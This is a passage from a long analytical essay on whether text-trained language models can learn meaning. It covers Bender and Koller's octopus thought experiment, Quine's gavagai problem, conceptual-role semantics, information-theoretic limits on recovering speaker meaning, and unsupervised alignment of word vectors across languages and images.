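4. Without such evidence, no system can work out which intents go with which expressions.
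5. Therefore, a system trained only on form cannot learn to understand language.

Most of the dispute is about premise 4. People's intents affect what they write, and we can often infer a cause from its effects. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare this to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. The comparison shows that premise 4 needs an argument, but it somewhat understates the octopus's difficulty, because astronomers know that their numbers are positions of the moon, while the octopus doesn't know what the messages refer to.

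Premise 3 is also less secure than it looks. Bender and Koller imagined training a model on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub and then asking it to run one. They thought this would be impossible, because the code does not show what a program does when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. In their view, such a model has partial grounding, a connection between the code and something beyond its form.

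But a unit test is itself text. If it can provide grounding, perhaps a novel that describes what a character saw before shouting "Bear!" can too. Bender and Koller can reply that a learner must already know how to read such a passage. But premise 4 was supposed to settle whether a learner could discover how to read it from the text.

### What the linguist has and the octopus lacks

Suppose that A and B speak the language of Quine's example, and that A types "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. A linguist standing beside A sees the rabbit and still cannot decide whether the term refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. The octopus never sees a rabbit. It can learn that "gavagai" often occurs near one group of words and the word for "storm" near another, but it cannot tell which of the two sentences reports a rabbit and which reports a storm. (If it could feel the waves during a storm,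 it might guess, but then it would have some evidence about the circumstances of utterance.)

The octopus therefore knows less than the linguist about whole sentences, not just about terms. Even if Quine was right that nothing settles what the term refers to, the sentence still has a stimulus meaning, which the linguist can discover but the octopus cannot. So Bender and Koller's argument depends only on underdetermination, not on the indeterminacy of translation, and someone who thinks that people's words have definite referents can accept it.

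Bender and Koller say that the octopus could not pick out the referent of a word from a set of physical objects. Quine's linguist, shown a rabbit, a coconut and a bear, could choose the rabbit for "gavagai". But anyone who picks out a rabbit also picks out its attached parts, so a machine could do everything that Bender and Koller ask without settling whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their attached parts.

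The comparison also separates learners by their evidence rather than by whether they are human. A linguist who had only the cable would be nearly as badly off as the octopus, although they could guess from what castaways usually talk about. An octopus with a camera on each island would have much of the evidence that Quine's linguist has.

### Would A notice?

Bender and Koller make two claims that are easy to confuse. They predict that A will eventually notice that something is wrong, which is a claim about behaviour. They also claim that the octopus would not understand the messages even if A never noticed, which no conversation could confirm or refute.

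Other researchers have confused the two. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) quotes a paper that cites Bender and Koller as if they had measured the performance of particular models. Another paper cites their claim that form is not enough and then proposes a new technique for training models on form, which could not help if the argument is sound.

The claim has not held up well as a prediction about the bear. Today's chatbots can readily suggest what to do with the sticks. Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Passing such a test is still easier than replacing B, whom A has known for a long time.

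Bender and Koller also had a general reason for their prediction. People constantly have new things to say, so an octopus without understanding would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training data, so they must predict words in some other way. The two sides disagree about whether that other way counts as understanding.

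But the success of current chatbots does not directly refute Bender and Koller, because most of them no longer fit the scenario. Developers now also train them on images and on people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller explicitly allowed that a model could learn meaning from such data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. Some systems also act. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a program that deletes a file and then finds that it can no longer open it, which connects the word "delete" to a result. The book suggests that this weakens the premise of the octopus argument, but notes that such feedback mostly reaches the model as text. It identifies no test of whether acting changes how a model represents what words mean.

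The images probably aren't why a chatbot can answer A's question, though. People have written a great deal about bears and sharpened sticks, and A wants an answer in words. The bear was therefore a poor test for a model trained on far more text than two castaways could write. Bender and Koller can still make their more general claim that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". But unless they say in advance what makes a test sensitive enough, they can dismiss any test the system passes.

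Failing the test would not settle whether the octopus understands language either, since someone can speak perfect English and have no idea how to fight a bear. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that the octopus test sets no specific conditions on who A and B are. The test has severe drawbacks, similar to those of the Turing test, if it is read as a definition of understanding.

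### If A never noticed

Even if the octopus wrote to A for forty years, saved her from three bear attacks and never aroused her suspicion, Bender and Koller would still say that it did not understand, because it had never connected the messages to anything outside them.

Their definition of understanding as getting from an expression to an intent does not establish this by itself. If every reply suits what A wanted, then something inside the octopus must vary with A's intents, and one would have to explain why that is not enough. Bender and Koller say that a neural network's internal representations are not communicative intents because they are not sufficient, for example, to build a coconut catapult correctly. But this test demands too much, since many people understand building instructions they could not carry out.

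Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, take the opposite view. They think a lack of "real" understanding doesn't matter if it makes no difference to what a system does. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people ascribe beliefs and aims to a system when this is the most effective way to explain and predict its behaviour. They would find it strange, for example, to deny that a robot doorman understood "Door!" if it saw that the speaker was carrying heavy boxes and opened the door.

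Many people would agree about the doorman, but its cameras, arms and training in recognising what residents want give it most of what Bender and Koller said the octopus lacked. The example supports the view that the right behaviour is enough for understanding, but it doesn't support the view that text is enough to produce that behaviour.

### Several ways to understand "door"

The "singleton fallacy" in Sahlgren and Carlsson's title is the mistake of treating understanding as one uniform thing. They distinguish four kinds, which a person can have in different combinations:

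- structural: using "door" correctly in sentences
- referential: recognising or picturing a door
- social: seeing that someone who calls out "Door!" wants help
- performative: being able to open it, or at least trying to

Someone who answers "Yes, it is" knows what the word refers to but misses the request, while someone who takes the boxes instead of opening the door misreads the request but still meets the need behind it. Structural understanding corresponds roughly to inferential meaning, and social understanding to intended meaning.

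Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that an octopus that had read only the messages between A and B could not cope with new topics. So they imagine it tapping the transatlantic internet cable and reading the world's web traffic for 20 years. They think it could then say something reasonably creative about fighting a bear with sticks, but concede that it would not recognise a bear or a stick if it met one.

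That concession gives Bender and Koller much of what they wanted. Both sides agree that text provides structural understanding but does not let a system recognise bears, so they disagree mainly about which of these counts as grasping meaning. "Fallacy" also seems too strong a word, since Bender and Koller said they were adopting a working definition. But the charge is fair against anyone who takes their conclusion, that a model cannot learn meaning, to cover all four kinds.

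Sahlgren and Carlsson also object to the definition. A simple chatbot that books restaurant tables sorts each reply into one of a few intents that its programmers listed. By Bender and Koller's standard, this chatbot would seem to understand language better than a model that reads almost as well as a person. Bender and Koller could answer that the chatbot covers only a tiny part of the relation M. They would have more trouble saying what the members of I are. Sahlgren and Carlsson ask whether intents belong to words, sentences or whole novels, and whether speakers are always right about their own.

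### Stamps, accordions and the king of San Francisco

Piantadosi and Hill question whether meaning depends on reference. "Wit" has no obvious referent. People easily understand the phrase "aphid-sized accordion", although no such thing exists. San Francisco has no king, but people can reason that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio. A treaty remains valid even if someone destroys the paper it is written on.

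Piantadosi and Hill's most detailed example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the referents cannot determine the concept. In each case, roughly, someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this "conceptual role" view, a word's meaning lies largely in how its concept relates to others. For example, when credit cards changed what counted as payment, people knew immediately that they could use the cards to buy stamps.

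Similarly, most people who know that force equals mass times acceleration can say little about what force and mass ultimately are. The equation relates its three terms to one another without exactly defining any of them, yet people's thoughts about it still have meaning.

These examples refute the view that every meaningful word needs a referent. They are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's view, which defines meaning in terms of intents and allows these to be about hypothetical worlds. People can intend to say something about justice or an imaginary king. The examples also do not show that the octopus has the full concept of a coconut, and Piantadosi and Hill admit that it lacks some parts, such as what a coconut looks like. They compare the octopus to people who did not know that water is H₂O and so could not identify it by its chemical composition. But those people could still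 find water in a river, whereas the octopus has no way to find a coconut.

Whether models have learned conceptual roles is a separate question, which Piantadosi and Hill think can be answered only by examining the relations among a model's internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes mixed behaviour. Some models that had learned who a celebrity's parent was could not name the celebrity when given the parent. They could when the facts were in the prompt, so the problem was how training had stored the facts, not a failure to grasp the relation. Other models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme but then made mistakes in applying it that no person who could define it would make. Such a model has learned part of the role of "rhyme scheme", but not the part that guides its use.

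### Do conceptual roles answer Quine?

Piantadosi and Hill distance themselves from Quine because they do not want to exclude reference from meaning altogether. They treat it as one optional part of a word's conceptual role. But they also say that having the right relationships between concepts "allows you to determine the reference", and Quine's proxy functions directly test that claim.

Describing a stamp as something people pay for and attach to a letter identifies stamps only for someone who already knows what "pay", "attach" and "letter" refer to, and the octopus does not. Under a proxy function, "stamp" keeps its relations to "letter" and "pay" but refers to the proxies of stamps. So if a conceptual role consists only of relations among words, or among states inside a model, it does not determine reference. This version of the conceptual-role view therefore leaves reference indeterminate,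 as Quine argued, for people as well as for models.

One can avoid this by including what people perceive and do in the conceptual role, as Ned Block's original account did. The role of "Gavagai" would then include people saying it when a rabbit appears, which rules out interpreting it as a report of a storm. But this only adds the kind of evidence the linguist already had, so an octopus with access to the richer role could rule out only the interpretations that the linguist can.

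Neither version answers Quine's argument, but Piantadosi and Hill may not need to answer it. If meaning is mostly inferential, the octopus could know most of what "justice" means even if nothing settles what "rabbit" refers to. But they cannot explain how "coconut" comes to refer to coconuts by appealing only to relations between concepts.

### A survey and five positions

The survey that found researchers evenly split over whether a text-trained model could understand language ran in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They considered a quite weak statement, given in full in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), that some such model could understand language if it had enough data and computing power. Anyone who rejected it had to believe, like Bender and Koller, that no amount of text would be enough. The respondents were mostly academics, and 37% had heard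 about the survey through Twitter, so they may not have been typical of the field.

Researchers who answered yes or no to that statement may have had different kinds of meaning in mind. Søgaard separates these kinds and finds 16 logically possible combinations of answers about what meaning models have and where it comes from. Researchers had defended only five of them.

| Position | Do models have inferential meaning? | Do they have referential meaning? |
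|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | no | no |
| Inference only | yes | no |
| Reference through structure | yes | yes, because their internal structure resembles that of the world |
| Reference through other speakers | yes | yes, because their words are linked to people's use of them |
| Reference for chatbots only | yes | only after training on human feedback |

Søgaard places Bender and Koller in the "syntax only" row with John Searle, and Piantadosi and Hill in the "inference only" row, but he suspects that the two groups largely agree. He finds it odd to deny that models have inferential meaning when they draw so many correct inferences, and he thinks those who deny it are merely calling inferential meaning syntax. Bender and Koller partly support him, granting that the model BERT has "probably learned something about meaning". Søgaard does not place Sahlgren and Carlsson, but their view of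 text-trained models would also fit the "inference only" row.

Quine's view does not fit neatly into any row of the table, because the table is about whether a model's words refer and takes for granted that people's words do.

Søgaard himself defends a sixth position, that both structure and links to other speakers can give a model's words reference. The octopus's words would gain reference through structure if it could match the pattern of the islanders' words with the pattern of something it can perceive. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the octopus could try many such mappings with enough time.

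Søgaard rejects the "chatbots only" position with a thought experiment. Suppose a text-trained model already converses so well that training on human feedback changes none of its parameters. The models before and after this training are then identical, yet according to the position, only the chatbot's words would refer. If people copied both models many times, some copies would understand language and others would not, although no one could find any difference between them. Søgaard considers this absurd. A defender could reply that history sometimes does matter in this way, since one of two identical banknotes can be a forgery because of who printed it.

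## How much of a speaker's meaning text can carry

Bender and Koller used thought experiments to argue that no amount of text would be enough to learn a speaker's meaning. Other researchers have tried to prove limits mathematically, which requires them to state exactly what evidence a learner has and what counts as success.

### Asking whether two expressions are equal

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from the unit tests that Bender and Koller had discussed. A programmer who writes "x = 3" and then "assert x == 3" states that two expressions have the same value, and such statements are usually true. English sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" make similar statements. The paper gives an imaginary learner an ideal version of this evidence. The learner can choose any two expressions and any textual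 context, ask whether the two have the same value there, and always get a correct answer.

The learner may ask a finite number of questions and must then store a representation of each expression. A second program receives two of these representations and a context, and must decide, without asking more questions, whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. If the second program is always right, the learner has reproduced the equivalence relation, which is part of inferential meaning.

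This is possible in any language whose expressions keep the same value in every context that allows them. For example, "2 + 6" equals 8 wherever it occurs. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each has the same value as "2 + 6". The first match is "8", so the learner stores its position in the list. The same search for "5 + 3" gives the same position. The search always ends because it will reach "2 + 6" itself if no earlier string matches. The learner needs to ask about each candidate in only one context, since the answer is the same in all of them.

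The learner knows that "2 + 6" and "8" are equal, but not that they stand for the number eight, because every answer would have been the same under a permuted interpretation.

### A secret number

The method can fail when an expression's value depends on context. In Python, "x + 6" equals 8 after "x = 2" and 11 after "x = 5", so an answer from one context may be wrong in another. If there were only a few contexts, the learner could ask about each one. Merrill and colleagues therefore built a family of languages for which no finite number of questions is enough.

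Each language has a number k, which may be infinite and is unknown to the learner. Each program in the language chooses a number n and defines an expression, "leq()", that is true if n is less than k and false otherwise. The learner has to work out when "leq()" is equivalent to "True" by asking about different values of n. Suppose k is infinite, so every answer is yes, and the learner stops after trying numbers no larger than 1,000. If k had been 1,001, the learner would have received the same answers and stored the same representations. But when n is 2,000, the two expressions are equivalent in the first language and not in the second, so the learner must be wrong about one of the languages.

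This proof requires the learner to be right in every one of infinitely many contexts. One more question, with n = 1,001, would distinguish these two languages. If n has a known upper limit, the learner can find k quickly by repeatedly halving the range. A person restricted to the same questions would fail in the same way a machine does. Merrill and colleagues said they had not proved anything about natural languages, but they expected a similar limit to apply.

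In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues trained a small model with the same design as GPT-2 on equations between logical formulas built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". A simple classifier used the model's representations to judge whether two new formulas had the same truth value, and was right 98.8% of the time. When the researchers changed the language so that some negations also reversed the values of symbols elsewhere in the formula, accuracy fell to 79.9%. The shifting values therefore made learning harder but not impossible.

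The value of an English expression can also shift with context. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" name the same character, but Lois Lane can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is. Wu and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-2 or BERT represented such differences, though these models are now very old.

### Entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) considers a model that assigns every text its exact probability. In the paper's simplest case, speakers choose each sentence at random, with equal chances, from all the sentences they believe. Everyone who says "John has two cats" also believes "John has a cat", so the second sentence is exactly as likely to come next as a repetition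 of the first. If the first did not entail the second, some people who said the first would not believe the second, so the second would be less likely to come next than a repetition of the first. Comparing the two probabilities therefore shows whether the first sentence entails the second.

Since people do not talk at random, the researchers proved a similar result for speakers who balance being informative against being brief and who gain nothing by telling listeners what they already know. They estimated that the test, if done by counting sentences in a corpus, would need about 10 billion sentences to work for four-word sentences and 10 million times as many for ten-word sentences.

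In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to real models, including Llama 2. It detected entailment better than chance, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. Sentences that followed from the preceding text tended to be more likely, not less. This is probably because people repeat themselves more than the theory assumed, for example when they explain something. Text therefore contains evidence about inferential meaning, but a researcher who misjudges why people write what they write can draw the opposite conclusion from it.

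### Meaning, background and utterance

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) is about intended meaning, which the discussion above does not cover.

Cheng and Cotterell describe communication with four variables:

- M is the meaning the speaker intends.
- C is the background that speaker and listener share, which includes both the circumstances of utterance and the earlier conversation.
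- U is the utterance, which the speaker chooses in light of M and C, often leaving out what C makes obvious.
- Z is a representation of the utterance, such as the numbers inside a language model that has just read it.

A decoder, which can be any procedure at all, then guesses M from Z.

They measure uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely possibilities is one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four is two bits. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning for someone who knows only the utterance. It is the sum of two terms:

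H(M|U) = H(M|U, C) + I(M; C|U)

H(M|U, C) is the uncertainty about the speaker's meaning that remains for a listener who has heard the utterance and knows the whole background, as when a remark puzzles everyone in the room. I(M; C|U) is the uncertainty that the background removes once the listener has heard the utterance.

Suppose "It's Monday" is equally likely to be a refusal, a reminder to put the bins out, an answer to someone asking what day it is, or a complaint. H(M|U) is then 2 bits. If the background always settles which one the speaker means, the first term is 0 bits and the second is 2. If the background always leaves two equally likely meanings, each term is 1 bit. Cheng and Cotterell assume that the first term is usually small, because people mostly understand one another.

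### From Fano's inequality to a ceiling

Let n be the number of possible meanings, p the probability that the decoder recovers the right one, and e = 1 − p the probability of an error. Theorem 1 comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory that relates errors to uncertainty.

Suppose someone who has seen Z and the decoder's guess wants to know the true meaning. They can first ask whether the guess was right. The answer removes at most H₂(e) bits of uncertainty, where H₂(e) is the uncertainty about an event with probability e. If the guess was wrong, n − 1 meanings remain, which is at most log₂(n − 1) bits, and this happens only in a fraction e of cases. Therefore:

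H(M|Z) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(n − 1)

Because the model computes Z from U, Z cannot contain any information about M that U lacks. H(M|Z) is therefore at least as large as H(M|U), and rearranging gives the theorem:

p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(n − 1)

H₂(p) and H₂(e) are equal. Since p is on both sides of the inequality, the ceiling is the largest p that satisfies it. This ceiling applies to every representation and decoder, including a perfect model trained on unlimited text.

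If there are four possible meanings and one bit of uncertainty remains, a decoder's error rate e must make H₂(e) + e log₂ 3 at least one bit. The smallest such e is about 0.19, where the two terms are about 0.70 and 0.30, so no decoder can be right more than about 81% of the time. A decoder can reach that figure if one meaning has probability 81% and the other three share the rest equally. But if the uncertainty is an even choice between two of the four meanings, the best decoder will be right only half the time.

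### Artificial languages and missing pronouns

Cheng and Cotterell built six artificial languages, each with ten meanings, ten backgrounds and fifteen words. Ten words had one fixed meaning each. The other five meant something different in each background, so on their own they gave no information about the meaning. The languages differed in how often speakers used the fixed words, from never to always. Small neural networks learned from 10,000 examples to guess the meaning from the word alone. Their best accuracy rose with the theoretical ceiling on accuracy and never exceeded it.

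The ceiling can be well above what is achievable. If speakers use the fixed words 40% of the time, the ceiling is about 66%, but the best possible strategy is right only 46% of the time. It gets all the fixed words right and one in ten of the others.

The second experiment used Mandarin, in which speakers can omit a pronoun that the listener can infer. Someone can ask "Do you have chewing gum?" without the word for "you". Cheng and Cotterell took about 905,000 television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, either expressed or, in about 20% of cases, omitted. They gave a sample of 50,000 to six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three trained on text alone and three also on images. For each model, they trained a small network to predict from the model's internal numbers which of twelve pronouns the speaker intended.

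The calculated ceiling on accuracy is about 93%. A crude strategy that copies the pronoun when the subtitle includes it and otherwise guesses "I" scored 85%, and none of the models did much better. These figures are high only because about 80% of the subtitles contain the answer. The crude strategy gets about a quarter of the omitted pronouns right. A decoder with 93% accuracy that made no mistakes on the expressed pronouns would get about two-thirds of the omitted ones right.

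The 93% figure is less secure than the theorem. Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for leaving the pronoun out. They probably calculated the remaining uncertainty from these forms alone, which would ignore the rest of the subtitle. A verb or a question mark can be a clue to who is meant, so a decoder that used such clues could in principle exceed 93%.

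Training on images gave the models no clear advantage, which is unsurprising because they were not given the television scene that went with each subtitle. Millions of photographs can train a model to recognize chewing gum, but they don't show whom the speaker in a particular scene is asking for some.

### Darkish red

For the third experiment, Cheng and Cotterell used records of a game from 2017. A speaker and a listener both saw three coloured chips. The speaker described one of them, for example as "Darkish red", and the listener clicked on a chip. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They then gave the same six models only the descriptions and used small networks to predict the colour.

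Since colours vary continuously, a guess counted as correct if it was within a distance ε of the intended colour, with each of three colour dimensions scaled from 0 to 1. To apply Fano's inequality, Cheng and Cotterell chose as many landmark colours as would fit at least 2ε apart and asked which landmark was nearest to the intended colour. For ε = 0.2 they calculated a maximum accuracy of 70%, and every model scored below it.

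Their proof for continuous meanings has a gap. It assumes that a guess within ε of the right colour always has the right landmark, which can fail near the boundary between two landmarks. Suppose the possible meanings are numbers from 0 to 1, the landmarks are 0, 0.5 and 1, and ε is 0.25. If the speaker is equally likely to mean 0.24 or 0.26, a guess of 0.25 is always close enough, yet the formula gives a ceiling of about 77%. The models stayed below 70% in the colour game, but the argument does not prove that they had to.

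The listener in the game only had to choose among three visible chips, which was easier than the models' task. A person who heard "Darkish red" over the telephone would have to guess a colour just as the models did. The first theorem likewise applies to a person who reads a subtitle without watching the programme. It distinguishes readers who know the background from those who do not, whether they are people or machines.

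### Putting the background into the text

The theorem limits what anyone can recover from the utterance alone. But C includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot normally reads too. Models also learn from whole conversations and novels, in which each remark comes with much of its background.

Let D be whatever part of the background appears in the text, such as earlier messages or a description of the scene. The reader's remaining uncertainty is then:

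H(M|U, D) = H(M|U) − I(M; D|U)

If an earlier message removes three-quarters of the one bit of uncertainty in the example with four meanings, the ceiling on the reader's accuracy rises from 81% to about 97%. If D included everything relevant in C, the reader would be as well placed as the listener in the room. In the colour game, a transcript could list the colour values of the three chips before the words "Darkish red", leaving the reader only three colours to choose from.

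Earlier text can show readers whom an omitted pronoun refers to. *Quantifying Discourse Support for Omitted Pronouns* (Zhang, Li and Hale, 2022) gives an example from a Chinese translation of *The Little Prince*. The narrator refers to himself once with a pronoun and then omits it in later clauses about drawing, yet native speakers know who is meant without a real scene to consult. *Transformer-GCRF* (2020), which describes a program that restores omitted pronouns in Chinese conversations, likewise reports that it is important to model how pronouns in neighbouring utterances depend on one another.

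A model can still fail to use information that is in the text. Li, Chen and He (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, had seven models from 2025 translate Chinese passages containing 269 omitted pronouns into English. None translated even half of the pronouns correctly. When the researchers marked the places where pronouns were missing, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 36% to 79%. The marks did not show who was meant, so the passages must already have contained the information needed to fill many of the gaps the model had got wrong. In other tests, the researchers gave two models up to four sentences on either side. The extra text helped one model find the gaps, but often it made no difference or made the results worse.

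Poor results therefore do not show that the text lacks the information, and Cheng and Cotterell's theorem does not show how much information a corpus lacks. I(M; C|U) combines what earlier text could supply with what only the scene could supply, and Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding background to future work. Some of this information surely never gets written down. If the speaker picks out one of three dinner guests with a glance and no one mentions it, a reader of the transcript, like the octopus, cannot tell which guest the speaker meant, though a camera could record the glance.

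### What no background settles

A camera or a longer transcript would not help decide between Quine's rival interpretations. Suppose there are two candidates for the correct interpretation of a whole language. On the ordinary one, "gavagai" refers to rabbits, and on the adjusted one, it refers to undetached rabbit parts. If the adjustments succeed, both interpretations predict the same utterances in the same circumstances, with the same probabilities.

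By Bayes' rule, evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well does not change the odds between them. A listener who starts with even odds has one bit of uncertainty about R and still has one bit after a lifetime with the speaker, so I(R; U, C) = 0 in the notation above. Someone who considers rabbits a more natural thing to talk about can start with odds that reflect that preference, but no observation will change them. The same is true of permuted interpretations.

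One could count this bit as part of H(M|U, C), the uncertainty that remains when the listener knows the whole background. Cheng and Cotterell take that term to be close to zero, which is reasonable given what they count as a meaning. By their standard, a listener who clicks on the right chip has recovered the speaker's meaning, whatever the word "chip" refers to. A model with the same background could do the same, but that would not settle Quine's question for the listener or the model.

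Even counting the bit there assumes that the variable has a value, because entropy measures uncertainty about that value. The speaker who omitted the pronoun meant "you", not "she", and could confirm it if asked. But if Quine was right, R has no correct value, so a listener or a model has nothing to be uncertain about.

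## Matching languages, colours and images without a dictionary

Unlike Quine's linguist, the octopus on the cable never sees what is in view when people say "Gavagai", but it might not need to. If the distributions of words form much the same pattern as the things they name, a learner could match the two patterns to work out which word names which thing, without ever observing the two together.

Researchers have tried to match pairs of languages, and words with images, without a dictionary. The procedure, called vector space alignment, maps one set of vectors onto another so that corresponding items coincide.

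### What a triangle settles

Suppose that English text supplies vectors for three words, with a distance of 3 between "rabbit" and "fox", 7 between "fox" and "storm", and 8 between "rabbit" and "storm". Text in an unknown language supplies vectors for "gavagai", "dumo" and "pelk", with a distance of 3 between "gavagai" and "dumo", 7 between "dumo" and "pelk", and 8 between "gavagai" and "pelk". These distances allow only one match between the two sets of words, which can be found without a dictionary or the sight of a rabbit. "Pelk" must be "storm" because it is not in the closest pair, and "gavagai" must be "rabbit" because it is farther from "pelk" than "dumo" is, which leaves "dumo" as "fox".

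This works only because the sides are unequal. If all three had length 5, the triangle would fit its copy in six ways, since it could be turned to any of three positions, with or without flipping it over.

| Sides of the triangle | Matches that fit | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 1 | nothing |
| 3, 8, 8 | 2 | which animal word is "rabbit" and which is "fox" |
| 5, 5, 5 | 6 | everything |

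The same holds for any number of words. Let X_ij be the distance between items i and j in one set, and Y_kl the distance between items k and l in the other. A match π, which gives each item i a partner π(i), is perfect if X_ij = Y_π(i)π(j) for every pair. A symmetry is a rearrangement of the first set that leaves all its distances unchanged. Applying a symmetry and then a perfect match also gives a perfect match. Conversely, if two matches are perfect, going to the second set by one and back by the other changes no distances, so the round trip is a symmetry. The distances therefore determine a match only up to a symmetry of the first set, and if a perfect match exists, there are exactly as many perfect matches as symmetries.

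In the toy language with the rabbit, the fox and the owl, the names could be rearranged in any way because "watches" could be reinterpreted to match. In an alignment, the distances on both sides are fixed, so most rearrangements make the fit worse. But this relies on the assumption that words with nearby vectors correspond to things that are close by the researcher's chosen measure, which is not contained in either set of vectors.

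Real distances never agree exactly, so a program looks for the match with the least total disagreement. Near-symmetries can then also produce errors. If two sides measure 7 and 7.1, an error of 0.2 can make the wrong match look better than the right one.

### Two languages

Researchers first aligned languages using a dictionary. *Translation in the Wild* (Balashov, 2025) traces the idea to Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who in 2013 learned a linear mapping from one language's word vectors to another's. A linear mapping can rotate, flip or stretch the whole set of vectors, but it cannot move one word independently of the rest, so a few thousand known translations are enough to fix it. The mapping can then be used to translate other words.

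Later methods dispensed with the known translations. A typical one has four steps:

1. Train word vectors for each language on text in that language alone.
2. Train one network to move the foreign vectors in among the English ones, and a second network to tell the moved vectors from the real English ones. Each improves against the other until the second can do little better than guess.
3. Make a provisional dictionary from pairs of words that are now each other's nearest neighbours.
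4. Compute the rotation that brings these pairs closest together, and repeat from step 3.

Søgaard reports that dictionaries made without supervision are often more than 85% correct. But the two sets of vectors must have similar shapes, and this isn't true for every pair of languages. In 2018 he, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found that the adversarial method of the time worked well for English and Spanish but got almost no words right for English and Finnish. Results improved greatly when they started from words that are spelled the same in both languages.

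Identical spellings and numerals help a great deal in aligning two languages, since a string like "1984" also appears in Finnish texts. Quine excluded such help from radical translation. In a passage that Dolan quotes, he set aside translation between kindred languages such as Frisian and English, where related words resemble one another. He also set aside Hungarian and English, which are unrelated but have "traditional equations that have evolved in step with a shared culture". Most successful alignments of two languages are closer to these cases than to radical translation.

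### What PaLM had read

Large language models translate well, although nobody trains them mainly to translate. Balashov suggests they learn to translate in two ways. "Local" learning uses passages where a sentence appears near its translation. "Global" learning connects texts on the same subject from different parts of the web, such as an English article about climate change and a German one about "Klimawandel". Global learning would be somewhat like aligning two languages without a dictionary.

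*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou and colleagues, 2023) examined the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. According to Balashov, about 1.4% of the data's 2,048-token stretches contained more than one language, and only 0.34% contained a sentence together with its translation. But PaLM's training text had 780 billion tokens, so even this small share held over 30 million translated pairs between English and 44 other languages.

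The translation pairs in PaLM's training data were good enough to learn from. Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of the French and English pairs. It scored 37 to 38 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference version. The same system scored 41 when trained on a standard collection of 40 million pairs. PaLM's data also contained labels such as "French:" before a translation. When Briakou and colleagues put similar labels into their requests, PaLM translated out of English much better.

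They then trained smaller models with and without the translated pairs. Without the pairs, a 1-billion-parameter model scored about 7.4 BLEU points lower when translating into English with no examples in the request, and about 5.9 points lower with examples. An 8-billion-parameter model scored only 2 to 3 points lower.

The larger model must have drawn on something besides the pairs that the researchers had removed, which gives some support to global learning. However, the data still contained other passages that mixed two languages, as well as names, dates and related words. Even an 8-billion-parameter model trained on supposedly English-only text could translate a little from languages in the Latin alphabet. Balashov suspects that some foreign text had slipped through, or that the model used words like "universidad" that also turn up in English. PaLM was not a radical translator, because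 it had been trained on millions of translations, and the reduced models still had many of the clues that Quine denied his linguist.

Translating between languages that never appear together in the training data is a harder test. Balashov notes that recent models reportedly translate reasonably well between Gujarati and Swahili, though they probably had no direct translations to learn from. But if a model has linked both languages to English, it can translate through English, much as a person could with two bilingual dictionaries.

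Balashov also describes an experiment with artificial languages that comes closer to radical translation. Researchers trained small models with GPT-2's design on several languages that recorded moves in the board game Othello, each in different words. The models did not form a common representation when the languages were presented separately. Adding "anchor" words that were the same in every language helped considerably.

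Othello shows why an anchor can matter. The starting position looks the same after a half-turn of the board or a reflection in either long diagonal. If games are equally likely in each of these orientations, they narrow the match between two sets of names for the squares to four possibilities. One shared name for a square off both diagonals is then enough to identify the correct match. Symmetry does not fully explain the models' failure, though, since they could have settled on any of the four matches. They apparently kept the languages separate because they could predict the next move without matching them.

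Another experiment with tiny models suggests that whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each language depends on the training data. When it was easy to tell which language a text was in, and the language helped to predict the answers, the models tended to store the same fact separately for each language. When the data were balanced and had fewer such cues, the models stored it once. So two languages can have matching structures that a given learner doesn't use.

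### The colour radio

Translating one unknown language into another does not connect either of them to the world. Søgaard therefore imagined an ordinary radio, tuned to a talk channel, that learns colour words with an added language model and one-pixel camera. In the broadcasts, "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts, while "yellow" and "turquoise" occur in somewhat different ones. After years of talk, the language model arranges the colour words much as people perceive the colours. The camera's readings have a similar arrangement, so aligning the two matches each word to its colour without any examples of a colour being named while the camera was pointed at it.

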